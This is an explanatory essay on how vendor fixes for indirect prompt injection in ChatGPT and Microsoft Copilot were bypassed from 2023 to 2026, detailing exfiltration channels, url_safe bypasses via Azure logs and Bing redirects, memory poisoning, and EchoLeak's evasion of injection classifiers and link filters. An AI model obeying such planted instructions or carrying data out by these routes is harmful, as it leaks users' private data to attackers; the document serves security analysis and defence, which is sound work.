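# How Fixes for Prompt Injection in AI Assistants Were Bypassed, 2023 to 2026

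## How planted instructions carry data out, and what a fix can close

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. An attacker puts instructions into something the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. Many assistants can open their users' mail, documents and past conversations, so the planted text usually tells the assistant to find private data and send it to the attacker. Security researchers call this exfiltration, and the route the data takes is the exfiltration channel.

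Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and on test applications built on GPT-4. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a language model retrieves outside text, whoever wrote that text can steer the model without accessing the victim's account.

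Reports of attacks on real products followed quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed seventeen of them, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the reported flaws, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. Such fixes may reduce a user's exposure or only shift it elsewhere, depending on which part of the attack they address.

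### The path of an attack

In an invented example, Ana asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like a newsletter, but it has a paragraph below the visible text, written in white on a white background. This paragraph contains instructions for the assistant to find the latest six-digit login code in the mailbox and to end the summary with an image whose address finishes with that code.

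For this to work, the assistant has to read the message. Email makes that easy because anyone can send Ana an email. An attacker can also put the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it. The text doesn't have to be hidden. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file can carry an injection, though white lettering or non-printing characters keep the user from seeing it. Ana only has to use the assistant normally, which makes this a zero-click attack. If the theft required her to click a link, it would be a one-click attack.

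Next, the assistant has to follow the planted instruction. The software joins Ana's request and her emails into one long text and feeds it to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this is dangerous because a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing inside the model marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats input as an instruction. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models.

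Still, assistants often don't obey planted instructions. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts OpenAI knows of to make ChatGPT hand over secrets fail because the model refuses. The same post describes a 2025 email attack that worked in half of tests, which is a good rate for an attacker who can easily send another email. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays outsiders for reports, similarly requires that a hijack succeed at least 50% of the time.

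The assistant then gathers the data. The attacker cannot open Ana's mailbox, but the assistant can because it works with Ana's permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

In the last step, the data leaves. The assistant finds the code, 493817, and ends its summary with a reference to an image whose address contains those digits. To display the image, Ana's browser requests it from the attacker's server, and the request includes the whole address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. The attacker reads the code in the log. The server can return a single transparent pixel, so Ana sees an ordinary summary. Marketers have long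 used the same trick to learn who opens their emails, by giving each recipient's image a different address.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a longer model of the attack with seven steps, including persistence (planting instructions in the assistant's memory) and lateral movement (spreading to other users and systems). Such steps matter for attacks that behave like malware. For a theft that starts and finishes within one request, the assistant only has to read the planted instructions, obey them, gather the data and send it out.

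### Channels and relays

Data can also leave without an image. The assistant can print a link with the data in its address, which sends the data if the user clicks it. If the assistant has tools, meaning functions that let it act on other software, it can write the data somewhere public; Microsoft's example is a public code repository. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which the attacker never receives the data directly but can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool. Each observation yields one bit. This is impractical for a document, but twenty observations are enough to reveal a six-digit login code, because the code has a million possible values and twenty bits can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

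Many chat programs load a link as soon as it appears, to show a preview. Willison (2024) warned that this can leak whatever the address contains, even if nobody clicks the link. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured the effect in a purpose-built test system that ran entirely on local machines. Planted text caused an unintended network request with a probability of about 0.89. Safety checks that looked only at the assistant's written answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the secret over several requests, so that no single one looked suspicious, made the theft less reliable and cut one measure of leakage by 73%. These figures don't measure the rate for any commercial product, but they show why checking only the answer is a poor way to detect the theft.

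Some channels run through a relay, a trusted service that passes a request on to the attacker's server. Suppose Ana's browser may load images only from a well-known search engine, and the search engine will fetch any picture on the web if the request includes the picture's address. The browser contacts only the search engine, which then contacts the attacker's server and passes on the code. The search engine is another confused deputy. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a reference catalogue of security weaknesses, describes a product that forwards a request without preserving where it came from, and so appears to be its source.

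### What the usual checks inspect

An allowlist is a list of the only addresses or domains that software may contact. OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of reputable sites is not enough. Many such sites support redirects, which send a visitor on to another address, so a check of only the first domain can approve a link that leads to the attacker's site. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them. A domain list also ignores the rest of the address, which is where the stolen data sits, so an attacker who can read the logs of any page on an approved domain can still collect the data.

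A Content Security Policy (CSP) is an allowlist that a web page gives the browser to enforce. It has separate directives for images, fonts, scripts and other types of content, and can set a default for types without their own directive. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft of the standard, explains that a policy's protection against exfiltration depends on its least restrictive list. For example, if a policy forbids all images, scripts and fonts but sets no default, data can still get out through other kinds of request. Data can also get out through images if the policy permits them from anywhere, even if it forbids everything else by default.

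A CSP also covers redirects, which the naive domain check does not, because the browser checks the new destination too. It does not cover a relay that fetches the attacker's page itself, because that second request never passes through the browser. It also does not apply to a phone app that draws its own images or a tool that runs on the vendor's servers.

Injection classifiers read incoming text and estimate whether it contains planted instructions. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. OpenAI doubts that such filters catch fully developed attacks, because a well-written one resembles a normal business email and spotting it is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge. David C objects to blocking known bad phrases for a related reason, because an attacker can endlessly reword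 the same instruction.

Even a good detection rate gives limited protection. If a classifier stops 95% of planted emails and an attacker sends twenty, each worded differently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. The model may still refuse to follow the instructions that get through, but an attacker who can test emails against the same product beforehand can send the wordings most likely to work.

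### What a point fix closes

A point fix closes one reported entry point or outgoing channel but doesn't make the assistant less likely to obey planted instructions. In Ana's case, the vendor might refuse images from unknown servers to block one way of sending data out, or strip white text from emails so that the assistant never reads it. After either change, the model would be just as likely to follow an instruction that reached it another way. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a 2026 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, states that one such defence addresses the channel and is not claimed to address prompt injection.

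Other measures act on different steps of the attack. Narrower permissions limit what the assistant can gather. Training the model and marking text from outside sources make the assistant less likely to obey planted instructions. Some newer designs act on several steps at once.

Vendors have a decent argument for closing the channel first. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Blocking an image is deterministic because the image stays blocked whatever the model writes. In 2025 Microsoft still described deterministic detection of injections as an open research problem. It also counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data, so by that definition closing the channel removes the vulnerability.

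Willison likewise argues that theft needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, and that removing any one of the three prevents it. Removing *all* outward communication is difficult, because he considers the ways a tool might leak data almost limitless. How much a fix to one channel achieves therefore depends on how many other channels the product has and how many its next features will add. Microsoft says it looks for variants of each reported issue, so a fix may also cover more than the report that prompted it.

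### Four ways an attack comes back

Ordinary software also suffers from partial repairs. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies flaws attackers exploit before a fix exists, calls a patch incomplete if it does not correctly and comprehensively fix the root cause. The team's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of the flaws detected in 2020 were close relatives of ones already public. Maddie Stone (2022), of the same team, put the share for 2022 at half or more as of June. In some cases the vendor had blocked only the path used in the demonstration, and attackers reached the underlying flaw by a different path.

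By that standard, nearly every point fix for prompt injection is incomplete, because the root cause is that the model follows planted instructions. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but nobody yet knows how to correct this behavior completely, so the standard is too blunt here. It is more useful to ask how the later attack got through. Re-exploitation, meaning any attack that reaches the same result after a fix, takes four forms.

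| Form | What happens after the fix | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | The attacker defeats the very check that the fix added | The vendor permits images only from approved servers, but a specially written address fools the check |
| Unprotected version | The attacker uses a version of the product that lacks the fix | The website refuses the image, while the phone app still loads it |
| New channel | The data leaves by a route the fix did not govern | The image check holds, but a link preview loads the address |
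| Reused relay | The attacker reaches an old relay from a new entry | The vendor filters emails but leaves the search engine's image fetcher open, and the next instruction arrives in a calendar invitation |

A bypass is the clearest evidence against a fix, because it shows that the check let through the kind of request it was meant to stop. Bypasses still differ in severity. An attacker who can extract only one digit per attempt is much worse off than before the fix, while one who can extract whole documents is not.

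When one version of a product lacks a check, the fault is in the rollout, and the check itself may work wherever it runs. When OpenAI introduced url_safe, its check on whether ChatGPT may show an image or link, Willison (2023) noticed in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that the iOS app did not have it yet. Embrace The Red treats the problem as a lasting one, because a developer in another part of a large company may not know that the defence exists. A newer release can also lack a protection that an older one had. Stone describes flaws that vendors had properly patched and that later became exploitable again in this way.

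A fix can work exactly as intended even if attackers later use a new channel to carry data out. The new channel disproves only the larger claim that closing the old one ended the danger. How much the fix reduced exposure depends on when the new channel opened. If it was already open when the vendor closed the first, the fix made the attacker search for it and perhaps did little else. If a new feature opened it later, the fix may have protected people until that feature exposed them again.

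A reused relay is closer to a failure, particularly when someone had already reported the relay, because the vendor then knew that data could leave through it and fixed only the entry point. The same relay can also be used in a bypass, so the label depends on the order of events. An attacker who uses an approved service to get past a newly added allowlist has bypassed the fix. The relay is reused if the service stays open and a later attack reaches it through a different entry point.

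## ChatGPT's safe-URL check and the ways round it, 2023 to August 2025

In late March 2023 the researcher Roman Samoilenko found that ChatGPT would display an image from any address the model wrote. ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that represents an image with a short line of text containing its address, and the web page automatically requested the image from that address. Samoilenko's attack, which Willison described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023), began on a website that added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the instructions made it display a single-pixel image, and the request for that image sent the visitor's chat data to the attacker.

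Johann Rehberger independently found the same flaw a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) explains that victims soon no longer had to paste anything. Once ChatGPT had plugins, add-ons that let it fetch outside content, a malicious web page could take over a chat and send out a summary of everything the user had written earlier. OpenAI replied that displaying images in this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

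Other companies treated it as a flaw. Microsoft, which had received the same report about Bing Chat, fixed the flaw in May 2023. *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2024), a set of conference slides, compares the vendors as of September 2023. By then Anthropic and Discord had also fixed it, as had Microsoft and Google in two developer products, while ChatGPT was listed as "won't fix". ChatGPT's status was the same in November, by which time Google had fixed its Bard chatbot too.

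Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* showed in September 2023 how an attacker could steal a whole conversation even though an image address holds only a limited amount of text. Some plugins could save a conversation as a document, a diagram or a video, and each returned a link to the result. The planted instructions made ChatGPT save the whole conversation with such a plugin and put the short link into an image address. The attacker received the link and opened it to read everything. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of this work and got only an automated reply.

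### What url_safe did

OpenAI added a check called url_safe to ChatGPT in December 2023, eight months after Rehberger's report. The day before, Rehberger had used the image leak to take a volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. When he looked again, the ChatGPT web page was sending an image's address to url_safe, an endpoint on OpenAI's server (a location that handles one kind of request), before displaying the image. The server returned true or false. If it returned false, the page left the image out, so the browser never contacted the attacker.

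OpenAI did not disclose how its server decided which URLs were safe. Most other vendors had used a Content Security Policy, which anyone can read in their own browser, but the rules behind url_safe were kept on OpenAI's servers. Rehberger guessed that the server might look addresses up in the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine. He tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check. The address for *a* passed but the one for *d* did not, though they differed only in that letter. Using one address per letter, he could still leak the word "hi".

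Another weakness was that the app made the call, so OpenAI had to build the check separately into every app. Rehberger suspected OpenAI had chosen this arrangement so that answers could keep appearing word by word without delay. He recommended moving the check to the server, where it would protect every app at once, and limiting how many images one answer could contain. Willison called the fix "half-baked" and expected someone to get data past it by hiding the data in subdomains or file names.

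url_safe still reduced the risk to people using the website. Attackers had been able to take a summary of a whole conversation in one request, but now they got only a few characters, slowly, through a series of requests that OpenAI could log.

### Addresses already in the conversation

In 2024 the security company Imperva sent test addresses directly to the endpoint and published the results in *From ChatBot To SpyBot*. By then the check seemed to be mostly a text search. An address passed if the same string already appeared in what the user had supplied, even if the string wasn't a valid address. The same condition applied to ChatGPT's browsing tool, which opens web pages.

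The reasoning behind such a rule is sound but incomplete. An address that was in the conversation from the start cannot contain anything the model added later. If a planted instruction tells ChatGPT to add Ana's login code to the end of an image address, the resulting address is new, so the text search finds no match.

However, an attacker can put information into the *choice* of address. The planted text can list several addresses and tell ChatGPT which to use in which case. All of them are then already in the conversation, so they pass the check, and the attacker learns something from which one ChatGPT requests. The rule also counted custom instructions and pasted text as the user's own, though an attacker might have supplied them. Imperva concentrated on custom instructions, the standing preferences that ChatGPT adds to every chat, because it had earlier found website flaws that would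 let an attacker get into an account and change them.

The check was even easier to bypass because it matched characters instead of whole addresses. The beginning of a listed address passed because it also appeared in the conversation. Imperva could therefore plant one long address ending in the whole alphabet and have ChatGPT cut it off at the letter to be sent. The attacker's server read the last character of each request.

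The endpoint also approved some addresses that had never appeared in the chat. A domain name with nothing after it passed, so an attacker could register one domain per letter for a dollar or two each. Any subdomain of google.com passed, as did any address under openai.com. Imperva pointed out that a redirect on a domain trusted in this way would defeat the check. It still judged the check fairly favourably overall, because taking large volumes of data unnoticed had become much harder.

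Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, worked out how much personal information an attacker could extract through ChatGPT's browsing tool. ChatGPT refused to insert a user's age into a web address, but it would open an address already in the prompt. Schwartzman hid a list of addresses, one for each age range, in a long piece of program code and had the victim paste the code into ChatGPT. ChatGPT then opened the address that matched the victim's age range. Even without an exact age, a remark about having just left school was enough for ChatGPT to pick a range.

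For longer values he used the cut-off trick differently. He supplied one address for each digit of a postal code, and the number of characters ChatGPT included from the address's ending represented the digit. One character meant 0, two meant 1, and so on up to ten for 9. A seven-digit code could therefore be sent in seven requests. Each digit needed its own address because ChatGPT would not fetch the same address twice. The model also kept getting the lengths wrong, so the planted text included a small program that ChatGPT ran to calculate them.

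ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited this method to ten digits, or about 33 bits. That is very little compared with the 2023 leak, but it is enough to steal a six-digit login code, which takes only six requests.

Both findings are bypasses, though Schwartzman thought a more careful comparison would stop the cut-off trick. OpenAI's bug bounty programme judged his report not applicable. He published it in June 2024 because the flaw affected every user of the current models. Neither his paper nor Imperva's post mentions a fix, and in September 2024 Rehberger still cited Schwartzman's work as evidence that url_safe let some information out.

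### The apps without the check

ChatGPT's iOS app had no url_safe check in December 2023, and OpenAI released its Android and macOS apps without one as well, though Rehberger had warned that each app would need its own. The image attack from April 2023 therefore worked in all three unchanged.

In 2024 OpenAI made the leak worse by adding a memory feature to ChatGPT, which stores facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. In May Rehberger reported that a web page could make ChatGPT store false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

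In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two problems, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The user asks ChatGPT in the macOS app to look at a web page. Instructions on the page make ChatGPT store a memory containing an instruction to end every future answer with an invisible image whose address contains the latest messages. After one visit to the page, every conversation goes to the attacker, including new chats about unrelated things.

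In July the planted text stopped working, but Rehberger found another version that worked. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247 of the app, three months after the demonstration, nine months after adding the safe-URL check to the website and seventeen months after the first report.

SpAIware worked against a version of ChatGPT that url_safe did not protect, so the fault lay in the rollout of the check. The fix stopped data from leaking, but a web page could still plant memories, and Rehberger advised users to review theirs regularly. The same image leak was common across the industry at the time. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products from five companies in which he had found and reported it.

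### Reputable domains with readable logs

After the apps were fixed, Rehberger looked for ways past the check itself. He reported several to OpenAI in early October 2024, weeks after the SpAIware fix, and presented them that December at Black Hat Europe, a security conference.

Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how Rehberger controlled ChatGPT remotely. He planted a memory that told ChatGPT to visit a page on the code-hosting site GitHub at the start of each conversation and follow the instructions there. The url_safe check approved GitHub. Because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already read, Rehberger numbered the pages and had the memory keep count, so that ChatGPT opened a new one each time. He could then change his instructions without reaching the victim again.

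Rehberger could not use GitHub to collect data, though. ChatGPT could have requested a GitHub address containing a secret, but the request would have ended up in GitHub's server logs, which only Microsoft can read. He therefore needed a site that url_safe approved, that accepted data in an ordinary page or image request, and that let him see what it received.

Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service that rents out file storage under the domain windows.net, met all three. Customers can log every request for their files.

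Suppose Ana's assistant is ChatGPT and the attacker has rented a storage account on Azure, uploaded a harmless picture and turned on logging. The planted instructions tell ChatGPT to end its summary with that picture and to add Ana's login code, 493817, to the picture's address. The app sends the address to url_safe, which approves it because it is under windows.net. Ana's browser then requests the picture from Microsoft's server, which returns it and records the full address, including the code, in the account's log. The attacker opens the log and reads the code.

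The attack used a real, undisguised address on windows.net, a domain owned by Microsoft, and Microsoft's service worked as intended. Microsoft is a reputable company, but the theft's success depends on who can read the request, which can't be determined from the domain's reputation.

| Where the image address points | url_safe result | Who can read the request | Does Ana's code reach the attacker? |
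|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own server | Unsafe | The attacker | No, because the browser never sends the request |
| A page on GitHub | Safe | Microsoft | No |
| The attacker's account on Azure storage | Safe | The account's owner | Yes |
| Bing links that redirect to the attacker's site | Safe | Microsoft, then the attacker | Yes, one character at a time |

Microsoft owns all three approved services in the table, but only one of them prevents the attacker from getting the code. A Content Security Policy that allowed windows.net would have had the same flaw as url_safe.

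The security company Tenable found the Bing route and reported it to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains that url_safe always approved addresses on bing.com. Each Bing search result links to a bing.com address that redirects to the listed site, so anyone whose page appears in Bing's index gets a bing.com address that leads to it. Imperva had warned about this kind of redirect on a different domain.

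Bing fixes these addresses in advance and an attacker can't add anything to them, so Tenable had to get a separate page indexed for every letter. This method could therefore carry much less data than the one using Azure storage. A Content Security Policy that didn't list the attacker's site would have stopped it, since such policies also cover redirects.

Tenable's account suggests one reason why OpenAI relied on reputation. It describes url_safe as a protection against malicious websites in general, including phishing pages that a user might open from a link. A site's reputation helps identify such websites, but it is poor evidence of whether a request carries stolen data, since the URL can lead to a harmless picture.

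OpenAI left both the Azure and Bing bypasses open for months. Tenable asked for an update six times between December and early March 2025, and its advisory lists no fix.

### A fix that didn't take, and an exit that stayed open

In April 2025 OpenAI tried to fix a flaw in a different part of ChatGPT, the way it handles prompts in links. ChatGPT accepts a prompt in a field of its web address called q, and at the time it submitted that prompt as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore write a link that, with one click from the victim, made ChatGPT read a malicious page or store a memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April. OpenAI gave a fix to 1% of users on 22 April and told Tenable on 30 April that everyone had it. On 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted, and two days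 later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas on how to fix it.

On 11 July OpenAI told Tenable that it had improved url_safe and added protections against automatic submission. These protections use a browser header that shows whether a request came from another site, which helps ChatGPT distinguish links planted elsewhere from its own. The April change had targeted an entry point, but it failed and the flaw remained, so nobody had to devise a bypass.

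The Azure route for sending data out also still worked. In the summer of 2025, Rehberger returned to ChatGPT because another new feature gave the model information from the user's past chats. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that this information was in the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. Instructions planted in a web page or PDF could make ChatGPT copy that information into an image address.

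Rehberger did not need a new bypass because some of those from October 2024 still worked. He named two approved domains, windows.net and apache.org, where an outsider could read the server's logs. He had asked OpenAI for updates several times in the month before publishing but had heard nothing. He recommended that OpenAI shorten and publish its list of approved domains, and let business customers set their own.

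This version could take data from earlier conversations, whereas SpAIware recorded only what users typed after the attack. OpenAI now relied on url_safe to protect more private data, even though it knew the check was faulty. It had not weakened the check itself.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* sent data out by the same route but began the attack differently. OpenAI had recently introduced Connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's files on services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. The security company Zenity hid instructions in tiny white type in a document and had the victim upload it to ChatGPT for a summary. Instead of summarising it, ChatGPT searched the victim's Google Drive for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to other services. The instructions included a story about a developer with a deadline, because ChatGPT was less likely to handle secrets without a reason.

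Zenity first pointed the image at an ordinary test server, and url_safe blocked it. Zenity then stored an image on Azure, linked the storage account to Microsoft's logging service and tried again. This time the image appeared and the keys turned up in the log. This is good evidence that url_safe could block the plain version of the attack, but also that changing only where the image was stored could get round the check.

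Zenity (2025) announced the attack on 6 August at Black Hat USA. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, Zenity had told OpenAI early, and OpenAI quickly patched the route used in the demonstration. The Decoder adds that the attack could move only small amounts of data, not whole documents. But even a small amount of data can include an API key, which can give an attacker wide access.

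AgentFlayer comes closest to a reused relay, although Azure recorded the request and did not pass it on. The attack arrived by a new method, an uploaded document, but sent data out by a route that OpenAI had known about for about ten months. If OpenAI had closed that route after the first report, Zenity would have had to find another.

### The tightening of August 2025 and what HackedGPT still showed

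Around August 2025 OpenAI tightened url_safe. According to Embrace The Red, the change stopped the attacks that Rehberger had shown at Black Hat Europe and those he published in the summer of 2025. By then outsiders could also no longer see the app's calls to url_safe, so they could not test addresses by watching the answers. OpenAI did not explain its approach until January 2026, when it was approving addresses that were already public on the web.

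On 5 November 2025 Tenable published *HackedGPT*, a report on seven flaws and techniques. Tenable did most of the work on the older GPT-4o model, then repeated some of it on ChatGPT 5.

Several of the seven concern a barrier inside ChatGPT. When ChatGPT needs to read a web page, it uses a second model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories or conversation. Instructions on the page can mislead SearchGPT but can't make it leak that data. Tenable got round this by planting instructions that made SearchGPT write further instructions into its answer. ChatGPT treats that answer as part of the conversation, so it followed the added instructions when the user sent their next message. Tenable calls this conversation injection. A display bug hid the added text from the user.

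| Flaw or technique | What Tenable showed |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the comments under a blog post | Worked on ChatGPT 5 |
| Instructions on a site that ChatGPT finds by searching | Worked on ChatGPT 5 |
| A prompt inside a link to ChatGPT | No full attack shown; OpenAI had reported protections in July |
| Bing links that pass url_safe | Worked on ChatGPT 5 |
| Conversation injection | Worked on ChatGPT 5 |
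| Hiding the injected text from the user | Worked on ChatGPT 5 |
| Planting memories through SearchGPT | Full attack shown only on GPT-4o |

Five of the seven therefore worked on ChatGPT 5, and one demonstration combined four of them to steal private information. SearchGPT read a comment under a blog post and passed hidden instructions to ChatGPT, which sent the information out through Bing links. The search attack required even less of the victim, who only had to ask ChatGPT about an obscure topic and did not have to choose to open a site. Tenable set up websites on such topics and showed the planted text only to SearchGPT, so that anyone else saw a normal page.

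It is less certain that the Bing links still worked after the August tightening. Tenable doesn't date its tests on ChatGPT 5. It was already writing about the model on 11 August, days after its release, so the tests could have come before the tightening or up to three months after it. Rehberger's account doesn't settle this either, because the attacks he describes as stopped used sites with readable logs, not Bing. Even if the tightening did block the Bing links, they had stayed usable for about eight months after OpenAI learned of them in December 2024.

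The memory flaw is also hard to date. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists it as reported on 30 December 2024 and still unpatched in March 2025. In November 2025 Tenable showed the full attack only on GPT-4o, which users could still select. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reports that OpenAI fixed some of the seven flaws in GPT-5 but that others remained. Tenable says it worked with OpenAI on fixes for some of them, and that prompt injection itself will probably not be fixed systematically in the near future.

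The tighter check blocked the best route anyone had shown for sending data out, which used Azure storage and could carry any data that fit in a URL. It did not block every route of that kind. In February 2026, *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) tested ChatGPT's web tool with an invented birth date, and the full date appeared in the log of a server standing in for the attacker's.

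## Copilot's filters and the EchoLeak attack, 2023 to 2025

Rehberger showed that text planted in a comment or advertisement on a web page could take over Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft later renamed Copilot, when a user opened the page and started chatting. After two turns of the conversation, the text made the chatbot display an image whose address contained a short summary of the page and the chat, along with any passwords on the page. Microsoft stopped this leak with a rule in the user's browser, whereas OpenAI later used a check on its own server.

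According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. A 2026 post on the same blog dates the fix itself to May. After the fix, Rehberger's earlier attacks no longer worked, and he could see a new Content Security Policy that let the chat page load images from only four addresses, all under bing.com. He could not tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else.

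The policy applied to every image on the page, whatever the model wrote. But one of the four approved addresses, www.bing.com, later served as a relay in an attack that the Cloud Security Alliance describes. The policy covered only what the page loaded automatically, so it could not stop a user from clicking a link.

### Invisible characters in a link

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, is built into programs such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and it can read any email or file its user can open. In early 2024 Rehberger found a way to steal data from it through a link. He described the method in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*.

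The attack began with an email or shared document that contained planted instructions. When the user asked Copilot about it, Copilot followed the instructions and searched for other messages without asking for approval. In one demonstration it fetched a login code for the messaging service Slack, and in another, sales figures. Copilot then displayed a link to Rehberger's website, with the data added to the end of the address in invisible characters.

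These characters are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol. Its "tag" characters mirror ordinary letters and digits, but most web applications don't display them. Suppose Ana's summary contains a link that ends with her login code, 493817, in tag characters. She sees a short, harmless-looking address. If she clicks it, her browser sends the whole address, and the attacker converts the invisible characters back into digits. Few people would click an address that displays their own login code, so the link needs this disguise, unlike the 2023 image attack, in which the image loaded before the user could react.

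Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he sent a demonstration of the complete theft, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. By 2 July his attack had stopped working. He published it on 24 August, after Microsoft had reviewed his draft.

Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying the invisible characters, showing clickable links and using its tools automatically. The only change he could see was that links no longer appeared. Microsoft did not respond when he asked how the fix worked, and Copilot was still vulnerable to planted instructions.

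The rule against outside images still worked, but the data left through a new channel. In July 2025 Microsoft cited its blocking of "certain untrusted links" as an example of how it looks for variants of a reported flaw, in this case the image leak. If Microsoft meant the 2024 change, it fixed that variant only after the same researcher had reported it separately, ten months after the first report.

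### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operated. In January 2025 they found that they could steal data from it by sending its user a single email, an attack they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack overcame four obstacles: a classifier meant to detect planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links, the need for a click, and a Content Security Policy.

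Neither EchoLeak nor the 2023 attack on Bing Chat needed a click, but the Bing Chat victim had to open a page containing the attacker's text, while EchoLeak's email arrived without any action by the victim. Ravia draws a similar distinction in calling EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw of its kind.

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a tracking page for the entry, shows a severity of 9.3 out of 10, from the assessment published with the entry in June 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows 7.5, which matches a second assessment added in July. Under the June assessment, the attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, while the July assessment counts only the loss of confidential data within Copilot. In both, the attacker needs no account and the victim does not have to do anything.

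### Getting the email read

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's emails, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attack could work only if this search found the attacker's email.

Many such systems convert each passage into a point in a mathematical space, where passages on similar subjects lie close together. They retrieve the passages whose points are nearest to the question's. A short email occupies one point, so few questions would retrieve it. Aim assumed Copilot might work this way and wrote a long email that the system would split into pieces. Each piece had a heading on a common office subject, such as onboarding or leave, followed by the same instructions. In Aim's demonstration, questions on various topics made Copilot retrieve the email.

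Aim also considered misspelling words to scatter copies across the space. With one of OpenAI's public models, a text and its misspelled copy could score as less similar than the phrases "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science". Aim did not use this method because it did not know which model Copilot searched with.

The victim therefore still had to ask Copilot a question. In Ravia's account, the email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question, whereas Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. EchoLeak was zero-click because the question could be an ordinary one about work.

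### The injection classifier

Microsoft calls planted instructions a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and uses XPIA classifiers to keep them from reaching the model. Aim's email got past the classifiers. It addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, which made it harder to recognise than an email telling Copilot to ignore its previous instructions.

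Office emails are full of requests, so the wording gave the classifier little evidence of an attack. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, partly because there are few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on. Microsoft says in one part of its documentation that the classifiers "detect and block" planted instructions, and in another, more cautiously, that they "detect and reduce" such attacks.

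Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that the email told its reader to take the most sensitive information from the model's context, which is everything in its input, including earlier messages and retrieved files. Aim calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Aim has built its own guardrails to detect scope violations.

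### The link filter and the click

Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. It recognised the most common Markdown format, in which the address comes directly after the link's text, but not the reference style, in which the text has a label and a separate line gives the address for that label. The chat page turns both formats into the same clickable link, so a filter that checked the finished page instead of the Markdown would have found the address in both cases.

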